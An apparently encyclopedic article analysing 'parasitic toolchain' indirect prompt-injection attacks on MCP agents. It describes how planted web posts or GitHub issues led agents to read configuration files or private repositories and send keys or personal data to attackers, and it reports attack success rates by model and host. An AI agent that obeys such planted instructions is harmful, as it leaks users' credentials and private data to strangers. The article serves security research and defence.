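# Parasitic toolchain attacks on the Model Context Protocol (MCP-UPD)

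## How the attack works and why the authors blame the protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications find and call external tools. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in late 2024, and developers now use it to connect large language models to email accounts, local files, databases and search engines, among other things. A model that can use tools to take actions, as well as write text, is called an agent. Agents also read a lot of text that their users didn't write, such as web pages and incoming mail, and anyone who can get text in front of an agent can include instructions in it. If the agent follows those instructions as though they came from its user, the result is an indirect prompt injection.

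A parasitic toolchain attack is an indirect prompt injection that makes an agent combine several legitimate tools for the attacker's purpose. The term comes from *Mind Your Server*, a preprint that Zhao, Hou and colleagues posted on 8 September 2025. Eight of its nine authors work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the ninth, Yuchong Xie, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They revised the preprint in November and later renamed it *Parasites in the Toolchain*. The 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic conference on computer security, accepted it under that title. Most of the paper concerns attacks that steal data, which the authors call MCP Unintended Privacy Disclosure, or MCP-UPD. They also surveyed 12,230 public tools, judged 8.7% of them usable in such an attack, and staged their own attacks on working agents.

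### An ordinary request

Suppose a user asks an AI application for the latest social media posts about a computer security conference. In MCP's terms the application is the host; Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor are two examples. The host contains the model and connects it to one or more MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools. A tool is a single function, such as searching posts or reading a file. The model knows each tool by a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the inputs it takes. Zhao and colleagues divide the handling of a request into seven steps:

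1. The host connects to its servers, and each server sends back a list of its tools.
2. The host formats the user's question and passes it to the model.
3. The model either answers directly or picks a tool and fills in the inputs. Here it picks the tool that searches posts, with the conference's name as the query.
4. The host sends this call to the server that offers the tool.
5. The server runs the tool and returns the result, in this case a batch of posts.
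6. The host passes the posts to the model, which can summarize them or call another tool.
7. The host shows the final answer to the user.

Each action the model takes depends on its context, which is all the text available to it at that point. At step 2 the context holds the user's question and the tool descriptions. By step 6 it also holds the posts, which strangers wrote. Step 6 can lead back to step 3, because the model may respond to the posts with further tool calls. This loop lets an agent complete a long task without the user specifying each action, and the attack depends on it too.

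### What the attacker needs

In their threat model, Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker can do only two things. The attacker can put text where a tool will later fetch it, such as in a forum post, a shared document or a web page in search results, and can receive data at an address such as an email inbox or a web server. The attacker controls no host, server or model, cannot read or alter the traffic between them, and need not know which files the victim keeps or which servers they have installed. The damage is limited to what the victim's host can already reach.

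The authors call this model conservative because it allows every component to be secure on its own. They write that the attack needs no direct interaction with the victim, which is right in the sense that the attacker never contacts anyone. But the victim still has to make a request that brings in the planted text, so the attacker has to guess what people will search for or read.

The attacker also has to guess at the victim's setup. The planted text in the paper's main example refers to a configuration file by its usual name and relies on the agent being able to send email, so it would achieve nothing on a machine that lacks either the file or a mail tool. An attacker can easily publish many such texts, so this limitation isn't very reassuring, but it does mean that an attacker who doesn't know the victim's setup can succeed only against fairly common ones.

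### From a planted post to a stolen key

In the example, a host has tools for web search, local files and email all switched on, a combination people choose for convenience. The attacker publishes a post that mentions the conference, so that searches for the conference will find it. In the rest of the post, the attacker tells any AI assistant that processes it to read the host's MCP configuration file and email the contents to the attacker's address, as if this were routine maintenance. The file contains API keys, the secret codes a program uses to prove it is allowed to use an online service. Anyone who has a key can generally use the service as if they were the key's owner.

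The authors call the opening phase parasitic ingestion. The victim asks the question about the conference, and the model calls the search tool, which is an ingestion tool because it brings in outside text that an attacker could have written. The tool returns the planted post along with genuine ones, and the post enters the context at step 6. Nothing has malfunctioned so far, and the tool has worked exactly as described.

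The next step is privacy collection. The model follows the first planted instruction and calls a tool that reads local files, one example of a "privacy access tool" in the study's terms. The keys are now in the context as well. Tools that read private data inside a particular application, such as chat histories or mailboxes, can serve the same purpose.

In the last phase, privacy disclosure, the model uses the email tool to send the contents of the file to the attacker's address. The email tool is a network access tool, the study's term for a tool that can send or publish text to a destination outside the user's control. Meanwhile, the user receives the search results and has no obvious reason to suspect anything.

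All of this can happen unseen if the host uses automatic execution, which runs tool calls without asking the user to approve each one. A host that asks first would show the user a request to read a configuration file in the middle of a search for conference posts, which at least gives the user a chance to refuse.

The attack can use different tools in each phase. *The Demo Site of Parasites in the Toolchain*, a companion website, lists chains of tools that took environment variables (settings that often include passwords), spreadsheet data, and the history of a chat channel. In some of these chains, the last tool published the stolen data in an online document or on a public platform, where the attacker could read it, instead of sending the attacker a message. The final phase therefore doesn't require a tool that looks like a messaging tool.

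### Is the protocol at fault?

Zhao and colleagues trace the attack to two gaps in MCP's design. One is the lack of context-tool isolation, which means that text a tool fetches from outside can directly influence which tools the model calls next. In the example, the stranger's post and the user's question are in the same context, and either can lead the model to read a file.

The other gap is that MCP doesn't enforce least privilege, the old computer security principle that a program should have only the access its current task requires. Looking up posts about a conference doesn't require reading the configuration file or sending mail, but both remain available. The authors argue that MCP provides no fine-grained way to restrict them.

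From this they conclude that the problem comes from the protocol and "not from intrinsic flaws in LLMs themselves". They argue, roughly, that when a model only produced text, a malicious input could at worst produce a bad answer, but MCP turned the model's output into actions on the user's files and accounts without adding security boundaries to match. The agent became a confused deputy, the standard term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate authority.

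Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, traces the problem to the models rather than the protocol. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he argued that models follow instructions in whatever text reaches them and cannot reliably tell where an instruction came from. His list of earlier exploits that extracted data through prompt injection includes attacks on ChatGPT in April 2023, Google Bard in November 2023 and Slack in August 2024. All three predate MCP, so the protocol can't be a necessary cause of this kind of theft.

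The study's own experiments also count against blaming the protocol alone. With the same hosts and tools, some models leaked data in most trials and others in none. Zhao and colleagues write that the attack's success "primarily depends on the model's reasoning and safety alignment", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the flaw is not in the models.

Still, there is good reason not to leave defense to the models. In *MCP Safety Audit*, Radosevich and Halloran (2025) asked Claude 3.7 to add a dangerous command to a system file. The model refused when the command was in coded form but carried out a plainly written version, though its reply mentioned the risk. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B refused such requests only when they contained an openly harmful word or phrase such as "steal" or "break into". The researchers concluded that nobody should rely on a model's guardrails alone. The strongest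 argument for blaming the protocol is that a limit on what the tools can reach would hold whichever model was making the calls.

Willison also puts some of the blame on MCP. Vendors promptly fixed nearly all of the earlier exploits, usually by blocking the route through which the data leaked. No vendor can do this for tools that users have combined themselves, which MCP encourages them to do.

Blaming "the protocol" is also rather imprecise. The host, not the protocol, passes tool results to the model at step 6 and either asks for approval or doesn't. Zhao and colleagues at one point describe the same two gaps as a weakness of MCP hosts. A more defensible claim would be that models can't reliably separate their user's instructions from a stranger's, and that neither MCP nor the hosts built on it compensate for this.

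### How new is the attack?

The earliest well-known attack on MCP was tool poisoning, which Invariant Labs disclosed on 1 April 2025 in *MCP Security Notification* (2025). The attacker puts malicious instructions in a tool's description. These reach the host with the rest of the tool list at step 1 and can affect the model before any tool has run. Users are unlikely to notice because, as *mcp tool poisoning* (2025) pointed out the same day, hosts typically hide these descriptions from them.

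Tool poisoning requires the victim to connect to a malicious server. Zhao and colleagues consider this assumption too restrictive for real deployments, and their attack doesn't need it. The instructions arrive at step 6, inside the results of a legitimate tool from a legitimate server. This distinguishes the attack from tool poisoning, but it also makes it an ordinary case of indirect prompt injection, so the difference can't by itself establish a new class of attack.

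Willison's essay is a more awkward precedent. It appeared on 16 June 2025, almost three months before the preprint, and describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. These are the study's three kinds of tool under other names. Willison had warned about the same combination in April and said that MCP tools could easily create it. The June essay also covers mixing tools from different sources. Zhao and colleagues cite an older post of his about a possible defense, but not the trifecta.

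Radosevich and Halloran had already demonstrated a chain across several servers in April 2025. They planted instructions in a file that ended up on the victim's computer, and the victim loaded the file into a searchable database. When the victim asked Claude to look up a topic there, Claude retrieved the instructions through one server, found two API keys through a second, and posted the keys to a company-wide Slack channel through a third. Their demonstration was weaker in one respect, because the user had told Claude to run whatever the search returned. In the later study's example, the user only wants to see some posts and hasn't given the agent permission to act on what it finds.

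Zhao and colleagues cite this work, but only in a general list of research on MCP security. They then write that, to their knowledge, nobody had "systematically explored" how to combine several servers or tools to get past the limits of each, a claim that depends heavily on the word "systematically".

The authors seem to have made their claim somewhat more modest. In the abstract of *Mind Your Server*, they announced "a new class of attacks", whereas in the later abstract they "identify and characterize" a pattern of privacy leakage. The introduction still lists a new attack class among the paper's contributions. In the review printed with the paper, the conference's program committee credited it with identifying an impactful vulnerability and with a step forward "in an Established Field", which seems about right.

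The authors leave two variants of the attack for future work: planted text could lead an agent to run commands on the victim's computer, or to write files there. Either could give the attacker lasting control of the machine, where the main attack only takes data from it. (Radosevich and Halloran had already demonstrated a version of the file-writing attack, in which Claude gave an outsider remote access to the victim's system.)

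The study does add a focus on combinations of servers and evidence on a larger scale than earlier work. Willison's essay warned users, and Radosevich and Halloran showed individual cases. Zhao and colleagues count how many public tools could supply each part of a chain and test complete chains on several hosts and models. The focus on combinations matters to anyone who vets MCP software, because a file server and a mail server can each pass a security review without a fault, and the danger appears only once somebody installs both alongside a tool that reads the web.

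## Counting risky tools on public MCP servers

People are more likely to end up with such a combination if its parts are common. To find out how common they are, Zhao and colleagues built MCP-SEC, which collects public MCP tools, sorts them by what they can do, and then runs them to check.

### How MCP-SEC works

MCP-SEC first gathers servers from the public directories PulseMCP and MCP Market and from Awesome MCP Servers, a public list on GitHub. It keeps only servers that a user can install and start with a single command (npx for JavaScript packages, uvx for Python ones). This restriction made it practical to run more than a thousand servers on one laptop, but it excluded any server that runs only on its owner's machines. The crawl produced 1,360 servers, more than half of them from PulseMCP.

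The system then connects to each server as a host would and asks for its tools. Together the servers offered 12,230.

Next, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the descriptions of all of a server's tools together. It labels each tool with any of the attack's three capabilities it has: ingestion, privacy access or network access. It also writes a short summary of each tool and a reason for the labeling. Three human reviewers check each answer and decide by majority vote.

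A description only shows what a tool is supposed to do, so in the last stage MCP-SEC runs the flagged tools in a real host such as Cursor. A program that simulates keyboard and mouse input enters a request naming each tool and waits for the result before moving on to the next. Where they could, the researchers planted marked material in advance, including fake secrets and outside text that they controlled. A fake secret in the log leaves little doubt about what the tool did. For tools that depend on outside services where the researchers couldn't plant anything, they had to judge from whatever real data appeared. GPT-4o reads the logs first, and the three reviewers then check its verdicts.

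| Capability | What counts as proof | Tools confirmed | Servers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | The log shows outside text entering the model's context | 487 | 128 |
| Privacy access | The log shows the tool reading a fake secret or other sensitive data, such as file contents, environment variables or message histories | 406 | 155 |
| Network access | The log shows a call to the tool with a fake secret or other sensitive data in its inputs | 190 | 96 |

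The standard for network access is the loosest. It requires a call that contains the data, but not a check that the data arrived, although the reviewers did look at what the tool returned. Because every request names the tool, this stage measures what a tool can do when a user asks for it. The researchers separately tested, on a much smaller set, whether a stranger's text can get a model to call the same tool.

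### What the count found

The labelling stage flagged 5,666 tools, or 46% of the total. After running them, the researchers confirmed 1,062, or 8.7% of all tools collected. Almost all of these (1,043) had a single capability, and only two had all three. The paper's example of a tool with all three runs any shell command the model gives it, so it can download a page, read a file and upload the contents.

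At least one confirmed tool appeared on 370 servers (27.2%), but only two servers offered all three capabilities. An attacker will therefore usually need a victim who has combined servers, which supports studying combinations, as the paper does.

Different kinds of server tend to supply different parts of the attack toolchain. Information retrieval servers were the largest source of ingestion tools (36 servers), although social media servers were slightly more likely to have one (28%). Privacy access tools were most common on development and testing servers, 29% of which had at least one. These servers routinely read configuration files and logs, which often contain passwords and keys. Network access tools were most common on communication and email servers (37%), followed by project management servers (15%). It would be normal for a programmer to install one server of each kind.

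Of the 370 servers, 82 had at least 100 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of developer interest, and several had more than 1,000.

Some of the reported figures are inconsistent, though this doesn't change the overall picture much. The separate groups of servers add up to 368, not 370. The paper also states that 90.5% of server categories cover all three capabilities, but three of the 14 named categories lack at least one, which leaves 79%. (The 90.5% seems to come from counting pairs of category and capability, of which 38 out of 42 are filled.) A server for the discussion site Hacker News is listed with nine network access tools and no ingestion tools, but the text describes it as an example of a server with many ingestion tools. If those nine tools are mislabeled, the error affects about 5% of all the network access tools in the study.

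### From single tools to whole chains

The 27.2% is the share of MCP servers with at least one of the three ingredients, not the share that are open to attack. A server that only searches the web counts towards it, although nobody could use that server by itself to steal a file.

A rough calculation gives a better idea of how often the ingredients come together. (The calculation is this reference's own, based on the study's counts.) Suppose a user picks five of the 1,360 servers at random. The chance that none of them has an ingestion tool is (1,232/1,360)⁵, or about 61%. The chance of having no privacy access tool is about 55%, and of having no network access tool about 69%. These add up to more than 100% because many selections lack more than one capability, so the overlaps have to be corrected for:

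chance of having all three = 1 − (0.610 + 0.546 + 0.693) + (0.317 + 0.369 + 0.414) − 0.206 ≈ 0.04

The second set of brackets contains the chances of lacking each pair of capabilities, and the last number is the chance of lacking all three. These figures account for the few servers reported to have more than one capability. A user with five random servers therefore has about a 4% chance of having all three capabilities. The chance is about 21% with ten servers and about 60% with twenty. The risk rises much faster than the number of servers, so it builds up quickly for people who install whatever looks useful and never remove anything.

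Users don't choose servers at random. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute studied 177,436 MCP tools and the download figures for some of their servers, and found that use is heavily concentrated. General-purpose servers, such as those that let an agent control a web browser, held 14.3% of the tools but accounted for 45.4% of downloads. Servers published by established companies provided under 5% of the tools but 45 million of the 78 million downloads. Downloads are only a proxy for use, but browsers expose an agent to text written by strangers, so the servers people favor are probably riskier in this respect than a random selection.

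Hosts also have built-in tools, which they send to the model in one list with the tools from the user's servers (Li and Gao, *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, 2025). If the host can already read local files, the user needs to add only ingestion and network access, and the same calculation gives about 11% for five servers and 32% for ten. The true figures may well be higher still, though someone who installs five database servers will have less variety than five random picks would give. Having all three capabilities doesn't mean an attack would succeed.

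### How far to trust the count

The biggest uncertainty is what happened to the other 4,604 flagged tools. Some presumably lacked the capability their descriptions suggested. Others may never have run properly. About 30% of the servers needed accounts that the researchers couldn't easily get, for instance because the service required a credit card or a company login. Other servers needed a database or other complicated setup, and several failed even when set up correctly. The researchers don't explain how many tools dropped out for each reason, so the results don't distinguish harmless tools from untested ones.

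For this reason 8.7% is probably too low, and the 46% from the labelling stage is probably too high. The undercount may be worst for network access, since tools that send messages or publish documents tend to need an account with an outside service.

When GPT-4o labelled the descriptions, reviewers agreed with 85.5% of the capabilities it assigned (its precision), and it found 98.0% of the capabilities the reviewers thought were there (its recall). When it judged the logs, its precision was 95.1% and its recall was 98.8%. The reviewers' agreement with one another was 0.72 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers usually call a score of 0.72 "substantial".

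But the reviewers saw GPT-4o's summary, reasoning and answer before judging each tool, and their form only asked them to mark the answer right or wrong. The labelling check took about 21 seconds per tool on average. Under those conditions it's easier to reject a bad label than to notice a missing one, so the recall figure especially may be too high. Seeing the same answer could also have made the reviewers agree with each other more often. The check would have been more convincing if they had labelled a sample of tools without seeing the model's answers.

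A more basic problem is that a description can leave out some of what a tool can do. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Anthropic's own server for Git, the version control system. One tool, meant to prepare a project's files for saving, also accepted files from outside the project, and a second tool would then show their contents. Few people reading the two descriptions would have guessed that the tools could together expose a user's private login keys. The flaw has since been fixed, but a method that starts from descriptions would tend to miss others like it.

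The same project shows how much a count can depend on the standard of proof. A language model judged that 2,131 of 4,806 servers, or 44.3%, had some ability to access files. Huang and colleagues then tested tools by planting fake credentials outside the area each one should have needed. They confirmed 150 cases, requiring evidence that the tool had overstepped and that a sandbox (a restricted environment) could stop this without breaking the tool's normal use. In 136 cases, the evidence of overstepping was the fake secret itself in the tool's response. Much of the difference between the counts arises because they measure different things, and many tools are supposed to read files. Even so, quoting only the 44.3% would give a very different impression from quoting only the 150.

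### What later studies counted

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the later study closest in scale, and it looks for chains directly. It presents SCAN-MCP, which analyzes source code, whereas MCP-SEC relies on descriptions. SCAN-MCP uses language models to identify possible links, where the output or side effects of one tool could feed another, and a program discards those that don't fit together. The researchers ran it on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. They published in November 2026 but collected the servers between April and July 2025, before the first version of the parasitic toolchain preprint appeared.

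SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, of which 8,422 involved a chain of tools. Each report describes a suspected flaw and outlines a possible attack, and Zha and colleagues warn that the totals don't measure how common real flaws are. They tried the suggested attacks on a sample of 100 servers in an isolated environment, and 19 of the 20 reported chains worked. In follow-up tests, running only the last tool in each chain never produced the same effect, which is good evidence that the danger came from the combination. The system also misses some chains. With its filters switched off, the researchers confirmed 27, but they had to check 96 reports to find them.

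The 19 working chains came from nine of the 100 servers, a much higher share than MCP-SEC's two servers in 1,360, but the two systems count different things. In one of SCAN-MCP's chains, an attacker gets around a list of forbidden commands by using one tool to write a script and another to run it. This chain could do serious damage without any tool that reads the web or sends data out. Zha and colleagues also assume that the attacker can already trigger tool calls at will, whereas the attacker in a parasitic toolchain attack must first get the model to read planted text.

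Another of their chains is much closer to that kind of attack. An agent using a browser server opens the attacker's web page, clicks the upload button and uploads a file from the user's computer. The vendor first said this was outside its security policy, then changed how the server handles uploads about two weeks later. All the tools in this chain belong to one server, and SCAN-MCP doesn't look for chains that use tools from several servers.

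*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) looks only at ingestion. It presents a system with the confusingly similar name MCPSEC, which predicts from descriptions whether outside text could reach the model through a tool. The system flagged 143 of 177 tools from 20 popular servers. When the researchers ran those 143, 104 could carry outside content to the model, 16 of them word for word and 88 in a rearranged form that could still hold instructions. In 132 of the 143, the code did nothing to filter the content.

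So at least 59% of the tools in that sample could bring in a stranger's text, compared with 4% in MCP-SEC's count. Part of the gap comes from the choice of servers, since all 20 were popular and used outside data. The researchers also got most of them running and analyzed each tool's response closely enough to notice that an attacker could write, for example, the title of a proposed code change on GitHub. They counted a tool if planted text could get through, whether or not a model would obey it. Still, the comparison suggests that people who use well-known servers should assume they have an ingestion tool, and that the calculation above is too optimistic for them.

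Zhang and colleagues also found that 3,007 of the 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry had an online address but no published package or source code. A crawl like MCP-SEC's has to leave these out because nobody can install them locally and test them. MCP-SEC's sample of 1,360 servers is also small compared with the 67,057 that Li and Gao collected from six registries, two of which MCP-SEC also used.

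A researcher has to contact live servers to see what is running. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, did this in July 2026, finding candidates through internet-wide scans, website certificate records and directories. He confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them. Of the 464 he reached in one scan, 193 were gone three days later, so a directory can be out of date within days.

Tool descriptions also don't show whether a server controls access. Of the 414 live servers Padilla tested, 380 didn't use OAuth, a standard way to check that a caller has permission. Some of those used passwords or keys instead, but in one scan 106 of 464 servers let callers use their tools with no credentials. Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared, from their names and descriptions, to run shell commands without authentication. An outsider could call such a tool directly, without first fooling a model.

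This danger differs from the one MCP-SEC measures. Padilla excluded servers that run on a user's own computer and attacks that plant text for a model to read. None of these studies recorded which servers people have installed together, and without that information nobody can say how many users have all the tools needed for a complete attack chain.

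## Testing complete attacks on working agents

Tools with all three capabilities put a user at risk only if planted text can get a model to use them one after another. Zhao and colleagues tested this in two experiments, using their own devices and accounts. They counted an attack as a success only if the private data reached the intended recipient, a stricter standard than they used for network access tools in their survey.

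### Ten chains in one host

For the first experiment, the researchers picked ten tools with each capability, favoring popular servers, and assembled them into ten chains. Nine were random combinations of tools from different servers, and the tenth used three tools from a single Microsoft 365 server. A researcher playing the victim made a routine request that brought in the planted text, such as asking Cursor to fetch a particular web page. Cursor had automatic execution switched on and used its Auto setting, which lets Cursor choose the model. The researchers don't identify the model. They ran each chain ten times.

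| Chain | Planted text arrives in | Private data | Data goes out as | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Web page | Local file | Gmail message | 8 |
| 2 | Web page | Environment variables | Slack message | 2 |
| 3 | Web page | A server's settings | Addition to a Notion page | 7 |
| 4 | Web page | Spreadsheet | Feishu online document | 6 |
| 5 | Email | Log of recent tool calls | New issue in a tracker | 3 |
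| 6 | Web page | Slack channel history | Campaign in the Instantly marketing service | 4 |
| 7 | Web page | Database contents | New issue in Linear, a project tracker | 1 |
| 8 | Web page | Monday.com work plans | Name of a Discogs music folder | 0 |
| 9 | Web page | Linear projects | Monday.com work item | 2 |
| 10 | Email | Older emails | Email from the same server | 3 |

The paper reports that nine of the ten attack chains worked, counting a chain as successful if any of its ten trials succeeded. Under this rule, even a chain that works one time in five has an 89% chance of being counted as successful (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Across all trials, 36 of the 100 attacks succeeded.

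An attacker who plants text where thousands of people will read it may need only one success, so it matters that nearly every chain can work. The trial rate is a better guide to the risk for a single user whose agent reads one planted page, although it averages over ten rather arbitrary chains.

The planted text entered the model's context in all 100 trials, so the 64 failures happened after that step. The paper doesn't report how often the model ignored the instructions and how often it began to follow them but didn't finish.

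The paper explains the differences between chains by suggesting that an attack is more likely to work if its tools have related functions. Chain 8 fits this well, since it requires putting somebody's work plans in the name of a music folder, which is an unrelated task. But chain 10 used three email tools from one server and worked only three times, and chain 9, which copied data from one project tracker to another, worked twice. Chain 3 worked seven times with tools that have no obvious connection.

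Ten trials per chain are also too few to support fine distinctions. If chains 1 and 10 were equally easy to exploit, a gap at least as wide as eight successes against three would turn up about 7% of the time. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the text's source, the type of data or the destination, because all three varied from chain to chain. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results and didn't test it separately.

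### One chain, many models and hosts

In the second experiment, Zhao and colleagues used only the most successful chain, which fetches a web page, reads a local file and sends a Gmail message. They tested it with seven model settings in five hosts: Cursor, the coding assistant Cline, the chat application Cherry Studio, and two agents that run in a terminal, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They wrote the planted instructions in a direct and forceful style, in an indirect and polite style, and in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. They ran each combination five times, again with automatic execution on.

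Adding up the trials across hosts and styles gives these totals. (Two rows have fewer trials because the authors report no results for DeepSeek R1 in Cursor, and the Auto setting belongs to Cursor alone.)

| Model setting | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 75 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 75 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 of 75 | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 of 75 | 16% |
| Cursor Auto | 9 of 15 | 60% |
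| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 of 75 | 71% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 of 60 | 75% |

The paper describes DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as "compromised in nearly every case". This is true if a case means a combination of host and style, since every combination had at least one successful attack. But the two models resisted more than a quarter of the individual attacks.

The polite version succeeded in 53 of 150 trials, the forceful version in 48, and the Base64 version in 29. Similarly, in the earlier *MCP Safety Audit*, Claude refused a coded command but carried out a plain one. Attackers seem to gain little from encoding the text, at least against these models.

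The paper also concludes that "the same model exhibits similar behavior across different MCP clients" (its term for hosts). This is trivially true of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, because every attack on them failed in every host. GPT-4.1 is a clear exception, leaking the file in 9 of 15 trials in Codex but 3 of 60 in the other four hosts combined. Claude 3.5 Haiku leaked it in 5 of 15 trials in Cursor and 6 of 60 elsewhere, and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranged from 7 of 15 in Claude Code to 13 of 15 in Cline.

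Zhao and colleagues don't discuss these differences. One possible cause is that hosts give the model different standing instructions and present tool results differently. Whatever the cause, a model's test results in one host may not carry over to another.

### Protocol or model?

The gap between models is awkward for the paper's claim that the fault lies with the protocol, but every trial used MCP in its ordinary form, so the experiment couldn't measure the protocol's contribution. A fairer test would run each model twice, the second time with the file tool disabled as soon as third-party text entered the context. The attack's success rate against DeepSeek R1 on this chain would then also be zero, even if the model still tried to follow the injected instructions.

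The best defense of the paper is that the protocol leaves the path to the file open on every attempt, so preventing a leak depends on the model, which resists only with some probability. If planted text fools a model 1% of the time and 100 agents read it, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%, assuming the attempts are independent.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, show how much persistence can help an attacker. According to figures reproduced by SuperAlign, a vendor, attacks on an agent operating a computer through its graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so the model probably resisted some attacks much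 more firmly than others. In a constrained coding task, the model withstood all 200 attempts even without safeguards.

Both explanations hold, because the model largely determined which of these attacks succeeded, and the lack of any limit on its tools determined how much a successful attack could harm the victim.

### How realistic were the tests?

Some features of the design helped the attacker. The victim in the second experiment asked for the attacker's page directly, whereas in the paper's main example a search happens to return it among genuine posts. The victim also had all the tools the attack needed. The experiments didn't test how well the attack works when the instructions are a small part of a long, ordinary page. The paper cites other research suggesting that injections can still work on such pages, which is reasonable but indirect evidence.

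Other features of the tests helped the defense. The researchers used three fixed styles and didn't refine the wording after a failure, as a real attacker could. So 0 successes in 75 attempts doesn't show that GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 is safe. Even for the same three texts, that result is statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 4%, and an attacker who adapted the text to the model might do better.

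The most debatable choice was to run everything with approvals off. Zhao and colleagues defend it by citing Anthropic's figures, which they report as about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users using automatic approval. But according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, which doesn't measure how many people ever do so. The figures also cover only one coding agent, whose users may be more comfortable with automation than people who connect an assistant to their email.

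More recent data makes the paper's choice look better. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. When Claude Code did ask for permission, users approved 97% of requests. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

In a more informative experiment from the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval.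 Still, refusals were so rare that turning on approvals in the attack study might have stopped fewer attacks than one would hope.

Manual approval is also becoming less common. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's main individual and team plans have by default sent tool calls to an automated check instead of the user, unless the user had already chosen another setting. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. The study assumed that tools run without a person approving each call, which is now normal for many people, but its hosts had no comparable automated check.

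### Newer models

All the models named in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and the leading developers have since made progress against injection. The closest evaluation to a repeat of the study is one that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026. It tested agents that controlled a web browser through MCP tools, with ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios in which a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as the theft of sensitive data.

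None of the 720 attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 when Claude Code's automated check was on. With permission checks bypassed, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, 5.83% of attacks succeeded with an automated reviewer and 19.03%, or about 137 of 720, succeeded with full access.

The comparison has limitations. Anthropic paid for it, and OpenAI updated its automated reviewer shortly before the results appeared. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic, but it optimized the attacks against an older Claude model, not the models being tested. The attacks were therefore new to every tested model but not adapted to any of them. A 0% result here has some of the same weakness as the 0% in the original study. For example, GPT-5 blocked every attack in the original study, but a later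 model in the same series failed nearly a fifth of the time against different attacks.

Other results from OpenAI's testing suggest a similar gap between familiar and harder attacks. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, noted that GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 against known injections arriving through connectors to outside services. It scored 0.910 on a harder test involving search and function calls. The lower score is more relevant to toolchain attacks because models use tools through function calls.

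Most of the available figures on adaptive attackers come from Anthropic. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, took two of them from the company's system card, the safety report published with a model. In coding tasks with 200 attempts per scenario, adaptive attacks had a success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8. In the same card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest injection success rate yet seen on an external benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a web summary of an earlier Anthropic card, gives a success rate of 0.1% for a single attempt against the previous model, Mythos Preview, on a Gray Swan benchmark developed with the UK AI Security Institute. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later card, reports that resistance to indirect injection improved again with Fable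 5.1.

The best models are now much harder to fool than most of those in the study, and an attacker using a few stock phrases would probably fail against them. But the results vary widely with the developer, the task and the number of attempts. None of these newer figures cover Gemini or DeepSeek, the two families that did worst in the original experiment. Many people also use older or cheaper models, and the 2025 results may still be roughly right for those.

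### Demonstrations on GitHub and Azure DevOps

Researchers have also shown this pattern in products that many programmers use at work. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* appeared on May 26, 2025, more than three months before the parasitic toolchain preprint. It describes an attack through the official server for GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. Anyone can report a problem with a public project there by opening an issue. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner planted instructions in one such issue, then had the project's owner ask Claude 4 Opus to look through the open issues.

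Claude read the planted issue, opened the owner's private projects and put what it found in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public project, where anyone could see it. The leaked details included the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. The researchers had set up these projects for the demonstration. Claude Desktop asks users to approve tool calls one by one by default, but the researchers pointed out that many users choose to always allow them.

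Invariant Labs concluded that training a model to behave well isn't enough, because Claude 4 Opus, a recent model with extensive safety training, fell for a fairly simple injection. The company sells security tools for agents, so it had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the demonstration supports it. The demonstration also shows that the number of affected servers is a limited measure of the danger. Servers with all three capabilities were very rare in MCP-SEC's count, but here a single, very popular one supplied the whole chain.

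In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began checking tool calls that involve public projects for secrets such as access tokens. This protects one valuable target, but the check would presumably not have caught a salary or a travel plan, because these look like any other text.

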